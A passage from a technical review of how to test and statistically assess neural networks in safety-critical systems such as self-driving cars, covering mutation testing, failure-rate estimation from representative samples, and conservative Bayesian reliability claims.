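The digit-recognition network misclassified about 2,400 of its 60,000 training images, or roughly eight per cluster. If every cluster had eight, a random subset of 5,000 images would include a misclassified image from about 49% of the clusters, and a subset of 20,000 from about 93%. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues don't report how accurate predictions from subset size alone would have been, so it's hard to tell how much the adequacy scores add. The mutation score probably adds something, because its predictions carried over from training data to test data better than the coverage measures' predictions did.

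It would be most useful for test sets whose size is misleading, such as thousands of slightly altered copies of a few images. All the test sets in the evaluation were random samples, so it didn't include any of this kind.

The "actual" fault detection rate is also less independent than its name suggests. The calculation assigns each misclassified test image to the nearest cluster from the training data, even if the network failed for a new reason. It then leaves out clusters that contain no images from the full test set. A subset with a rate of 1 has therefore found every known kind of failure present in the full test set, but it may still have missed other faults.

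Abbasishahkoo and colleagues assume that the training and test data have similar distributions, and say that a network should be retrained if a shift makes it inaccurate. But a team may not notice the shift. The predicted rate also doesn't count failures in any condition missing from both datasets, because those failures have no cluster.

The method also needs many failures that it can group into clusters. The networks in the evaluation were 89% to 97% accurate on their training data, which left thousands of mistakes. A pedestrian detector as accurate as SMIRK's might make too few mistakes for a reliable regression. Every cluster also counts equally, so a predicted rate of 0.95 doesn't show whether the missing 5% are harmless or involve children.

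### Do mutants resemble real faults?

There is good evidence, including a study of production code at Google, that tests which kill mutants in conventional software also find real bugs. Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, questioned whether this reasoning carries over to learned models and whether the mutation operators are realistic. For example, one operator shuffles the weights of a trained network, which is not a mistake a programmer would make.

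Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, made the first comparison with real faults. They collected 86 reproducible ones, such as unsuitable loss functions and errors in training data, each with a corrected version. They trained every faulty and corrected network five times, made mutants of the corrected ones, and recorded how often each test exposed the fault and how often it killed each mutant. Their measure of similarity is

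overlap = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) / Σ max(M(t), F(t)),

where M(t) is the share of runs in which test t kills the mutant and F(t) is the share in which it exposes the real fault. Suppose three tests expose a fault in 100%, 60% and 0% of runs, and kill a mutant in 60%, 60% and 40%. The overlap is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6.

DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median overlap for 64 of the 86 faults, and DeepMutation++'s for the other 22. But overlap was low for both tools, with medians of about 0.15 to 0.25 across DeepCrime's operators and below 0.20 for DeepMutation++'s. Both did worst on faults in the training data, such as duplicates and missing values, which is a serious gap because neural networks learn their behaviour from data.

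A newer method is meant to produce realistic mutants without the retraining. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) trains a second network to predict how one of DeepCrime's changes would alter a network's weights. On 12 real faults, the median overlap was 0.181 for TensorMutation, 0.130 for DeepCrime and 0.058 for DeepMutation++. Random changes of the same size as TensorMutation's reached 0.117. TensorMutation's advantages over DeepCrime and over the random changes were not statistically significant. So far the method works only on small, fully connected classifiers, which are much simpler than the networks that process camera images in cars.

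Abbasishahkoo and colleagues reply that mutants don't have to look like real faults as long as the mutation score predicts how many faults a test set will find. This is a fair defence of TEASMA, because its regression corrects for mutants that are easier or harder to detect than faults. But it doesn't justify relying on a high mutation score without a regression that relates it to fault detection.

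### Mutating the messages in a driving system

Even realistic mutants of a single network would show little about whether the rest of the car can cope with that network's mistakes. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, June 2026) proposed altering the messages between a driving system's modules instead. For example, a mutant could delete the car in front from the list of objects that the perception module sends to the planning module, but only between the second and third seconds of a scenario. Other mutants could add an object that isn't there or shift a pedestrian's position.

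Engineers would derive these changes from a hazard analysis, which works back from accidents to the unsafe commands that could lead to them and then to the causes of those commands. The tests would be simulated driving scenarios. A scenario weakly kills a mutant if the altered message changes the steering, throttle or other controls but causes no safety violation. It strongly kills the mutant if the car breaks a safety rule that the original system obeyed. A test suite is adequate once it strongly kills every mutant that can affect the controls.

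Applying this to SMIRK could show whether its 25 scenarios are demanding enough. If the car still stopped in time after the system failed to detect the pedestrian for one second, the scenarios would be too easy to reveal such a lapse.

The proposal is a research agenda and has not yet been tested in an experiment. Shin notes that nobody has shown that scenarios which kill these simple mutants also reveal the more complicated failures of real systems. Simulators can also give slightly different results from run to run, which makes it hard to tell whether a mutation changed anything.

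The rule for harmless mutants also needs improvement. If no scenario in the suite even weakly kills a mutant, Shin would assume the system can safely tolerate it and leave it out of the assessment. But a suite of only empty roads would never kill a mutant that deletes cars or pedestrians, so all those mutants would count as harmless and the suite could pass as adequate.

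## Estimating a failure rate from representative samples

Estimating how often a network will fail in use requires assessment testing, in which the tester labels inputs drawn from the operational profile and counts the failures. Mutation scores and fault counts do not provide this estimate. The result depends heavily on what the tester counts as one failure.

### Frames, encounters and hours

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1% of frames, and the car is in danger only if the detector misses ten frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing any given ten frames is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If the detector always either sees the pedestrian in all ten frames or misses all ten, the chance is 10⁻², even though the miss rate per frame is the same.

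Real detectors fall in between, because a pedestrian who is hard to see in one frame is usually still hard to see a tenth of a second later. If each miss is followed by another 90% of the time, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.4%, which is far closer to the worst case than to independence.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines dangerous failures as sequences of wrong outputs. Each definition pairs a driving situation with the patterns of wrong outputs that would cause a crash in it. For example, a car waiting to turn left could crash if its detector missed an oncoming vehicle for long enough that the car began the turn. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies this approach to a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, loses the vehicle after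 nine consecutive misses. Five more misses lead to a crash, so a tester should count runs of 14 missed frames for this scenario.

A tester who knows how often encounters happen can convert a failure rate per encounter to a failure rate per hour. If a car meets ten pedestrians an hour and the system fails in one encounter out of 100,000, it fails about once in 10,000 hours.

Dependence between frames also reduces the amount of evidence. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent tests that n frames are worth:

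effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same encounter. With 100 encounters of 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 frames are worth only about 198 independent tests. It is simpler and safer to count them as 100 encounters. Even these may not be independent if they all took place on the same wet evening.

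Some errors matter much more than others. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) score a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake or swerve to avoid it, and a phantom object by how much speed the car would lose. On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. A plain error count would therefore mostly include errors with little effect on the car, although the share depends on the thresholds. They recommend using the scores to find the failures most worth examining, but not to replace tests in which the network's outputs control a car.

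Mistakes in the labels become a problem when the failure rate is low. Suppose a network is wrong on 0.1% of images and the labels are wrong on another 0.5%. The network and the labels will disagree on about 0.6% of images, six times the true failure rate. Testers can correct most of this overestimate by rechecking every disagreement, since there are few. But rechecking doesn't reveal cases where the labeller and the network made the same mistake, such as overlooking a distant pedestrian at dusk. If such cases are common, the estimated failure rate will be too low.

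### When no test fails

If a network fails with probability p on each of n independent, representative tests, the chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is approximately −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, at least 95% of sets of tests of that size would include a failure. It is not the probability that this network's failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the assessor believed before the tests.

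The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two. Testers should fix the rule for stopping before they start, because extending the test after a failure gives the network a second chance to pass. Suppose testers plan 3,000 tests but continue to 4,740 whenever they see one failure, then apply the bound for one failure. Under this procedure, a network that fails exactly 0.1% of the time would pass in about 7.6% of cases instead of 5%. If developers retrain the network to remove the failure, they need a fresh set of tests.

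### How many tests to plan

Allowing no failures keeps the number of tests low, but it rejects many networks that meet the permitted failure rate. If that rate is 0.1% and a network's true rate is 0.05%, the network has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure.

Wiesbrock gives a standard formula that limits both kinds of mistake. If p₀ is the highest tolerable failure rate and p is the lower rate that developers expect their network to have, the number of tests should be at least

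n = (z₁ · √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ · √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)².

Here z₁ depends on the accepted risk of rejecting a network whose true failure rate is p, and z₂ depends on the accepted risk of approving one whose true failure rate is p₀. Each is 1.645 when the corresponding risk is 5%. The table assumes 5% for both risks, an expected failure rate half the tolerable one, and one minute to label each image.

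| Tolerable failure rate | Tests if no failure is allowed | Tests by the formula | Labelling time for the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 31,500 | 525 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 31.5 million | About 300 working years |

In 31,500 tests, a network with the expected failure rate would fail about 16 times, and one at the tolerable limit of 1 in 1,000 would fail about 32 times. The tester would accept up to about 22 failures. A network that is much better than it needs to be requires far fewer tests. If its expected failure rate is a tenth of the tolerable one, roughly 6,000 tests are enough to check the same limit.

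Measuring the rate precisely takes even more tests. Wiesbrock's formula is n ≥ (z/d)² · p, where n is the number of tests, p is the failure rate, d is the permitted error in either direction and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the permitted error is 20% of the rate itself, the tester needs about 96 failures, whatever the rate. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, that means labelling about 96,000 images.

### Getting more from each label

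*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* gives the example of a hospital checking a network that classifies scans as malignant or benign. The hospital can collect plenty of scans from its own patients, but confirming a diagnosis may take a biopsy, so it wants to estimate the network's accuracy on all the scans by labelling only a few.

The method relies on a rule from statistics, the law of total variance:

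Var(H) = E[Var(H | Z)] + Var(E[H | Z]),

where H is 1 if the network is right about an input and 0 if it is wrong, and Z is something the tester can see without a label. The first term is the variation among inputs with the same Z, and the second is the variation between inputs with different Z. If the sample contains each value of Z in the same proportion as the full dataset, the second term no longer adds to the error of the estimate.

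The network's confidence in its answer is an obvious choice for Z. On three networks that read handwritten digits, sampling by confidence needed only 20% to 38% as many labels as simple random sampling for the same precision. But testers can't rely on confidence when they most need to discover that something is wrong. When the researchers trained networks on data with the labels of two digits swapped, so that the networks were confidently wrong, sampling by confidence needed about three to four times as many labels as simple random sampling.

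*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* selects test inputs using the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, the one just before its answer. It divides each neuron's range of outputs into 20 sections and starts with a sample of 30 random inputs. It then repeatedly draws 300 random groups of five inputs and adds to the sample the group that brings its distribution across the sections closest to that of the full dataset. This method needed 38% to 71% as many labels as simple random sampling, and about half as many in a typical experiment. The saving was smallest, about 30%, for the most accurate network, whose 98.7% accuracy is still lower than safety-critical uses usually require.

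Another approach is to deliberately label more of the inputs that the network probably gets wrong, then correct for having done so. Take 10,000 images, including 1,000 that the network is unsure about. Suppose it gets 190 of those wrong and only ten of the other 9,000, for a failure rate of 2%. A simple random sample of 200 images would contain about four failures. A tester who takes half the sample from the unsure images would find about 19. The correction is to count each failure in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

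estimated failure rate = (1 / (n · N)) · Σ zᵢ / πᵢ,

where n is the number of labels, N is the number of images, zᵢ is 1 if the network fails on image i and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the chance of picking that image in a single draw. In the example, each failure on an unsure image adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, and each failure on another image adds 0.9. The estimate is right on average, and its standard error falls from 1.0 to 0.5 percentage points.

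If the network's confidence doesn't predict its mistakes, and it gets 2% of both groups wrong, the estimate is still right on average. But its standard error rises to 1.3 percentage points, higher than for a simple random sample, because each mistake in the high-confidence group changes the estimate by almost half its value.

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compared eight sampling methods on eleven networks. One was DeepEST, their earlier method from *Operation is the hardest teacher*, which starts with a random input and then mixes random choices with choices that favour suspicious-looking inputs. Another was a form of active testing, in which the labels collected so far help decide what to label next. It sorts the inputs into ten groups and takes each new one from the group where another label should reduce the variance most. These are the average numbers of failures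 found with 200 labels when the methods that need a guide used the network's confidence:

| Method | Handwritten digits | Photographs in 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 14.6 | 78.0 |
| Matching the last hidden layer | 15.6 | 70.4 |
| Active testing by group | 28.2 | 86.2 |
| Weighting by low confidence | 69.8 | 143.6 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 136.4 |

Sampling weighted toward low-confidence inputs found nearly five times as many failures in digits as simple random sampling. However, most methods, including simple random sampling, estimated accuracy about equally well. DeepEST's estimates were less precise. Matching the last hidden layer did not repeat its earlier advantage and was among the worst methods on the photographs with 100 classes. Another method picks a group of inputs and then an input within it. A few confident mistakes affected its estimate so much that it was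 sometimes more accurate with 50 labels than with 800.

A team that also wants to find failures it can learn from therefore has good reason to use weighted sampling, but it cannot count on this to halve the number of labels needed for the estimate. The image classifiers in this comparison were only 57% to 95% accurate, so the results may differ for networks that rarely fail.

### Adding up small regions of the input space

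These methods get one result, right or wrong, from each labelled image. Dong and colleagues try to learn more from each image by also testing the network on slightly altered copies, assuming that a small enough change leaves the correct label the same. They expanded a model that Zhao, Huang and colleagues introduced in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021).

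Their main example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square, and the network has to give it the correct label, as if it were telling red traffic lights from green ones. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the square into cells so small that all points in a cell should have the same correct label. The distance between the closest known points with different labels determines the size. Here it leads to 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
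2. Estimate how often inputs will fall in each cell, by placing a small bell-shaped curve around each known point and adding up the curves.
3. Run the network on random points in each cell to estimate its share of wrong answers. The label of the known points in the cell serves as the correct answer. If the cell has no known points, the network's own most common answer counts as correct. If it has points with different labels, the method assumes that the network is always wrong there.
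4. Add up the results to get the probability of misclassification per input (pmi):

pmi = Σ Oᵢ · λᵢ,

where Oᵢ is the probability of cell i and λᵢ is the share of wrong answers in it. A cell that receives 1% of inputs and has 2% wrong answers adds 0.02 percentage points. The uncertainties in Oᵢ and λᵢ combine into a variance V for the total, and the 97.5% upper bound is the estimate plus 1.96 · √V.

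The estimated pmi was 0.489%. Weighting all cells equally would have given 0.298%, because the network made most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs were also most common. Dong and colleagues report an upper bound of 0.490% and a variance of 0.000004, but with that variance their formula gives a bound of about 0.88%. The reported bound is correct only if the figure listed as the variance is actually the standard deviation.

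The estimate is also much lower than the network's 1.8% error rate on its test data. On two other artificial datasets, the estimates were 0.83% and 0.52%, compared with test errors of 8.0% and 0.79%. If the test data followed the operational profile, the test error would also estimate the pmi, and the two should roughly agree. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the networks' robustness to small changes, but the rule for empty cells could also be responsible. If the network gets every point in an empty cell wrong, the rule counts its wrong answer as correct, and the cell appears to have no failures. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule breaks down where a network does worse than random guessing.

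Images have far too many possible cells. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and dividing each into just two ranges would produce 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells. Dong and colleagues instead use a variational autoencoder (VAE) to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and estimate how common it is in that smaller space. They then pick images at random, test the network on small changes around each one, and take a weighted average:

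pmi ≈ Σ wᵢ · λᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the estimated probability of the region around image i.

The weights appear to count frequency twice. The model assumes that the dataset follows the operational profile, so common kinds of image are already more likely to be picked, and the weighting then increases their influence again. Under that assumption, a plain average would be the right estimate. On handwritten digits, the weighted estimate was much lower than the plain average.

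Computing time is another limit. Wrong answers within a region can be too rare to find by random sampling, so the method breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones, such as a chance of one in a million into six successive chances of one in ten. Each region still took 6.7 seconds for CIFAR-10 photographs, and at that rate 10,000 regions would take about 19 hours.

Dong and colleagues applied the method to a simulated underwater robot that recognises six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. They traced how a misclassification could bring the robot too close to the equipment it was inspecting, then drew a fault tree, a diagram for calculating the chance of an accident from the chances of component failures. Working backwards through the tree from a safety target for the whole robot gives the pmi that the network has to achieve. That target could come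 from the safety record of human divers, but they note that little such data may exist.

Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data, lowered the underwater robot's estimated pmi. But on a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign, it reduced a standard measure of detection accuracy from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness. An assessment limited to small changes to images would miss this loss.

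The model also assumes that all inputs within a region are equally likely and that the estimates for different regions are independent. Random pixel changes imitate rain and glare poorly, so a low failure rate around an image of a dry road is weak evidence of how the network will perform on the same road in the rain. The estimate covers only classification, not whether the network locates an object correctly, detects it in time or keeps track of it.

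### Estimates for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide inputs into situations that people can name, such as a rainy night, and keep a separate estimate for each. They tested the method on a detector for road users and traffic signs, using 10,000 annotated images from a large driving dataset. Each person in an image counts as one test. If the network finds r people and misses s, the estimated detection rate is

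(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

This is the same as starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The method also gives an uncertainty of 2 / (r + s + 2), which starts at 1 and shrinks as evidence accumulates.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
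| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk make up less than 0.1% of the total, so they barely affect the overall detection rate. They are also too few for a precise estimate, and the method's probability model gives a detection rate of between about 10% and 44% in that situation. That whole range is below the overall rate of 65%, so the overall rate doesn't apply there. Engineers could respond by collecting more data or by excluding such conditions from the operational design domain (ODD).

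The method's overall figure is the average of the estimates for each situation, weighted by how often the situation occurs. It is again 65.3%, but with 21 times the uncertainty of the simple total. Herd and colleagues conclude that the simple total is overconfident, which is true if it is applied to one situation or to a different mix of weather. But for the average over the same mix, a random sample of 24,650 independent cases has a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points, however much the detection rate varies between situations.

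The method can account for uncertainty about the current situation. If the car's software is 80% sure that it is raining, a miss counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. Systematic mistakes about the weather distort the estimates more. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned results from clear days to fog at dawn, even a small share of misassigned results visibly raised the estimate for fog, because there was so little real data for those conditions.

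The number of tests needed grows with the number of situations. After n tests without a failure, the formula gives an estimated failure rate of 1/(n + 2), so reaching 0.1% takes 998 tests in each situation. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, which would need about a million tests in total. Herd and colleagues suggest organising the situations in a hierarchy to reduce that number, but they have not yet tried it.

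The method assumes that the failure rate is the same throughout each situation (the uniformity hypothesis) and treats all failures within a situation as equally serious. Missing a distant, mostly hidden pedestrian counts the same as missing one directly in front of the car. The method also gives old results as much weight as new ones, so the estimate can stay favorable after the network's performance starts to decline.

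## Claims about very rare failures

Passing n representative tests without a failure gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n. Testers can run enough tests to support a limit of one failure in a thousand, but some safety requirements are a million times stricter. Critical aircraft systems, for example, are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a system that only just met the requirement would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

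### Why testing runs out

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which means a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

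Extrapolating from the debugging record with a reliability-growth model can also require impractically long testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% to 0.08% of inputs as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of these at ten inputs a second would take about 340,000 years. Frequent faults show up early, so each repair helps less than the last and the next fault takes longer to appear. Extrapolation also assumes that repairs don't make the program worse, which is hard to defend for a neural network because retraining may change all its weights.

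Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion. But testers would have to show that the versions fail independently, which means showing that joint failures are about as rare as the target for the whole system. That takes as much testing as showing that a single program meets the target. Littlewood and Strigini add that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Networks trained on similar photographs probably share weaknesses too.

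Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 days. This doesn't help with a network that processes many camera images every second.

### What a clean record supports

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer should expect after a period without failures. Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, and has run for t₀ hours without failing. An observer who knows nothing about λ might start by treating all its values as equally likely. The clean record makes high values less believable, in proportion to e^(−λt₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have lasted t₀ hours. Averaging the chance of lasting another t hours over these updated beliefs gives

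P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t),

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards.

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer should give the system a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and only about a 9% chance of running another 10,000. To give it a 50% chance of running a billion hours without a failure, they would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours.

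### How far a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the 3/n rule, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death to support a claim that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the test plan allowed for one death, the distance would be about 435 million miles.

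Claims about less serious outcomes are easier to check because those outcomes are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would support a claim that an automated vehicle matches that rate. However, the benchmark is uncertain, since Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes.

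It takes much longer to show that a car is better than human drivers. If H is the human death rate and the car's true rate λ is 20% lower, testers need enough miles for the upper bound on their estimate to fall below H:

λ + 1.645 · √(λ/n) < H, so n > λ · (1.645 / (H − λ))² ≈ 5 billion miles.

The same 100 cars would need about 225 years. Over that distance, the self-driving cars would average about 43 deaths and human drivers about 54, a difference that chance can easily hide. Even then, a car that really was 20% safer would pass only about half the time. Raising its chance of passing to 80% would require more than twice the distance.

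A larger fleet of 10,000 cars would drive 275 million miles in less than seven weeks. But the cars would then already be in widespread use, and the aim was to show that they were safe before that.

### Starting from partial confidence

These calculations ignore what an assessor knows before testing, such as how engineers designed the system and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But few assessors can justify a complete distribution. If they choose its shape for convenience and the tests produce few or no failures, that choice can largely determine the conclusion.

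In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then find the most pessimistic conclusion among all the prior distributions that fit those beliefs. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed the approach, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it to systems that sometimes fail during testing.

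Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a system meets its engineering target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act). The system then handles n demands without failing, and the assessor wants to know how confident to be that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands.

The worst prior has only two possible failure rates. It puts the 80% exactly at the target, ε = 0.0001, because systems that only just meet the target get the least benefit from a clean record. It puts the other 20% just above the limit, p = 0.001, because the unacceptable systems closest to the limit are the hardest to expose. The assessor's confidence is then at least

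0.8(1 − ε)ⁿ / [0.8(1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.2(1 − p)ⁿ].

After 1,000 demands without a failure, the two terms are 0.724 and 0.074, so the confidence is 0.724/0.798, or 91%. Reaching 95% takes about 1,730 demands. The number depends heavily on the initial confidence:

| Confidence that the target is met, before testing | Failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
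| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |

The 3/n rule would require about 3,000 demands, although its "95%" means something different. CBI requires more testing than the 3/n rule if the assessor starts with little confidence or wants to claim a limit close to the target. With 80% initial confidence, CBI would need over 150,000 demands to support a limit of 1.1 failures in 10,000, compared with 27,000 for the 3/n rule. No amount of testing can support a limit below the target, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the system is better than that.

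Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to become 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor starts out only 10% confident, the distance rises to 476 million miles.

CBI loses this advantage once deaths occur. To support a claim of 20% improvement after 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles even with 90% initial confidence, about 16 times as many as the standard method. Under the worst-case prior, any car that meets the target is now almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles, so 43 deaths are overwhelming evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

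### Where the confidence has to come from

The initial confidence must rest on evidence other than the road tests, or the assessor would count the same miles twice. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the record of similar systems, failure-free simulation, and checks on a simpler safety subsystem that can stop the car without machine learning. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes that strong initial confidence could reduce the testing needed to a feasible amount.

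Littlewood and Strigini doubt that past projects can supply such strong confidence. If a development method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes give 86%, and eight give 90%. A project counts as a success only if its product actually achieved the extreme target, which can take years of use to establish. Nobody has a convincing measure of how similar the new product is to the old ones.

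A separate safety subsystem is more promising because engineers can keep it simple enough to verify. However, its success rate depends on the hazards it must handle, and those depend on the main driving software. Retraining the main network could therefore weaken the evidence for the safety subsystem, even if the subsystem itself stays the same.

Zhao and colleagues warn against using a falling rate of disengagements (occasions when a human driver takes over from the software) as evidence of safety. The rate depends partly on how alert the drivers are and how much they trust the software, and a decline over many updates doesn't show that the latest update was an improvement.

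Another option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers had to achieve the rest of the required safety with separate protection systems.

### Cautious about which claim?

An assessor might ask whether the failure rate is below a limit, or how likely the system is to handle the next 1,000 demands without failing. Zhao and colleagues show that the prior that gives the most pessimistic answer to one kind of question can produce overconfidence when reused for another.

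Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the worst-case prediction about future demands across all priors that fit the assessor's beliefs. In one example, the assessor wants a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will succeed. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, the assessor needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure.

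Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior with these three probabilities requires 46,861 demands. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the exact shape of the uniform prior, which the assessor may have chosen only because it makes the calculation easy.

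If the assessor's prior beliefs are too vague, a single failure can leave a doubt that no number of later successes will remove. Suppose the assessor has stated only how likely the failure rate is to be below one in a million. In the worst prior that fits this statement, all of that probability is on a failure rate of zero, which one failure rules out. The remaining probability can all be on a single very high failure rate, and later successes can't change that. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the system is very reliable but not perfect.

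After a failure, developers often fix the fault and start counting again from zero. Littlewood and Wright, cited by Salako and Muhammad, found it more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing. With the uniform prior, the total then rises from 4,602 demands to 9,229.

### When one trial affects the next

Most of these formulas assume that each mile or demand is independent of the others. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider an assessor of self-driving cars who doubts this assumption. For this assessor, failures increase the amount of testing needed, and consecutive failures increase it further because they suggest that the car may keep failing in adverse conditions.

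In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a system that classifies driving situations as safe or unsafe. They found that if the assessor has any doubt about independence, even with a clean record the worst-case confidence first rises as correct answers accumulate, then eventually falls towards zero. A very long clean record could mean that the system is good, or that it has stayed in easy conditions where even a bad system would rarely fail. More driving in the same conditions doesn't help distinguish these explanations.

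This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that a longer record normally makes a system less trustworthy. The results stayed close to the standard ones for longer when the assessor was nearly sure of independence and had strong initial confidence in the system.

### Logs that don't record the kind of failure

Salako and Muhammad (2026) mainly study records that lack detail. They consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous movement (a missed detection). Some logs record that a failure occurred but not which kind.

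In their example, the assessor is initially 90% confident that the monitor fails at most about once in nine billion decisions. If there are no failures, it makes no difference whether the log records the type of failure. But if the first failure comes after about 900 billion correct decisions (25 million hours at ten decisions a second), the log affects how much further evidence the assessor needs. Restoring the assessor's confidence takes about ten billion further correct decisions if the log doesn't record the type of failure, and about ten trillion if it does.

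Knowing the type of failure makes the worst-case conclusion worse. Suppose the failure was a false alarm. Under the assessor's beliefs, the monitor could be a good one that makes almost no false alarms and whose few failures are nearly all missed detections. A false alarm is then strong evidence that the monitor isn't a good one. If the log doesn't distinguish the two types, the assessor sees only one failure, which even a good monitor would eventually produce. CBI still gives the worst conclusion consistent with the recorded evidence, but that conclusion would be worse if the failure type had been recorded.

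The ten trillion figure also depends on the assessor justifying a minimum rate for each type of failure, here one in 10¹⁵. If they can justify a minimum only for the two types combined, no amount of further success is enough. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real car, and such tiny minimum rates would be hard to justify in practice.

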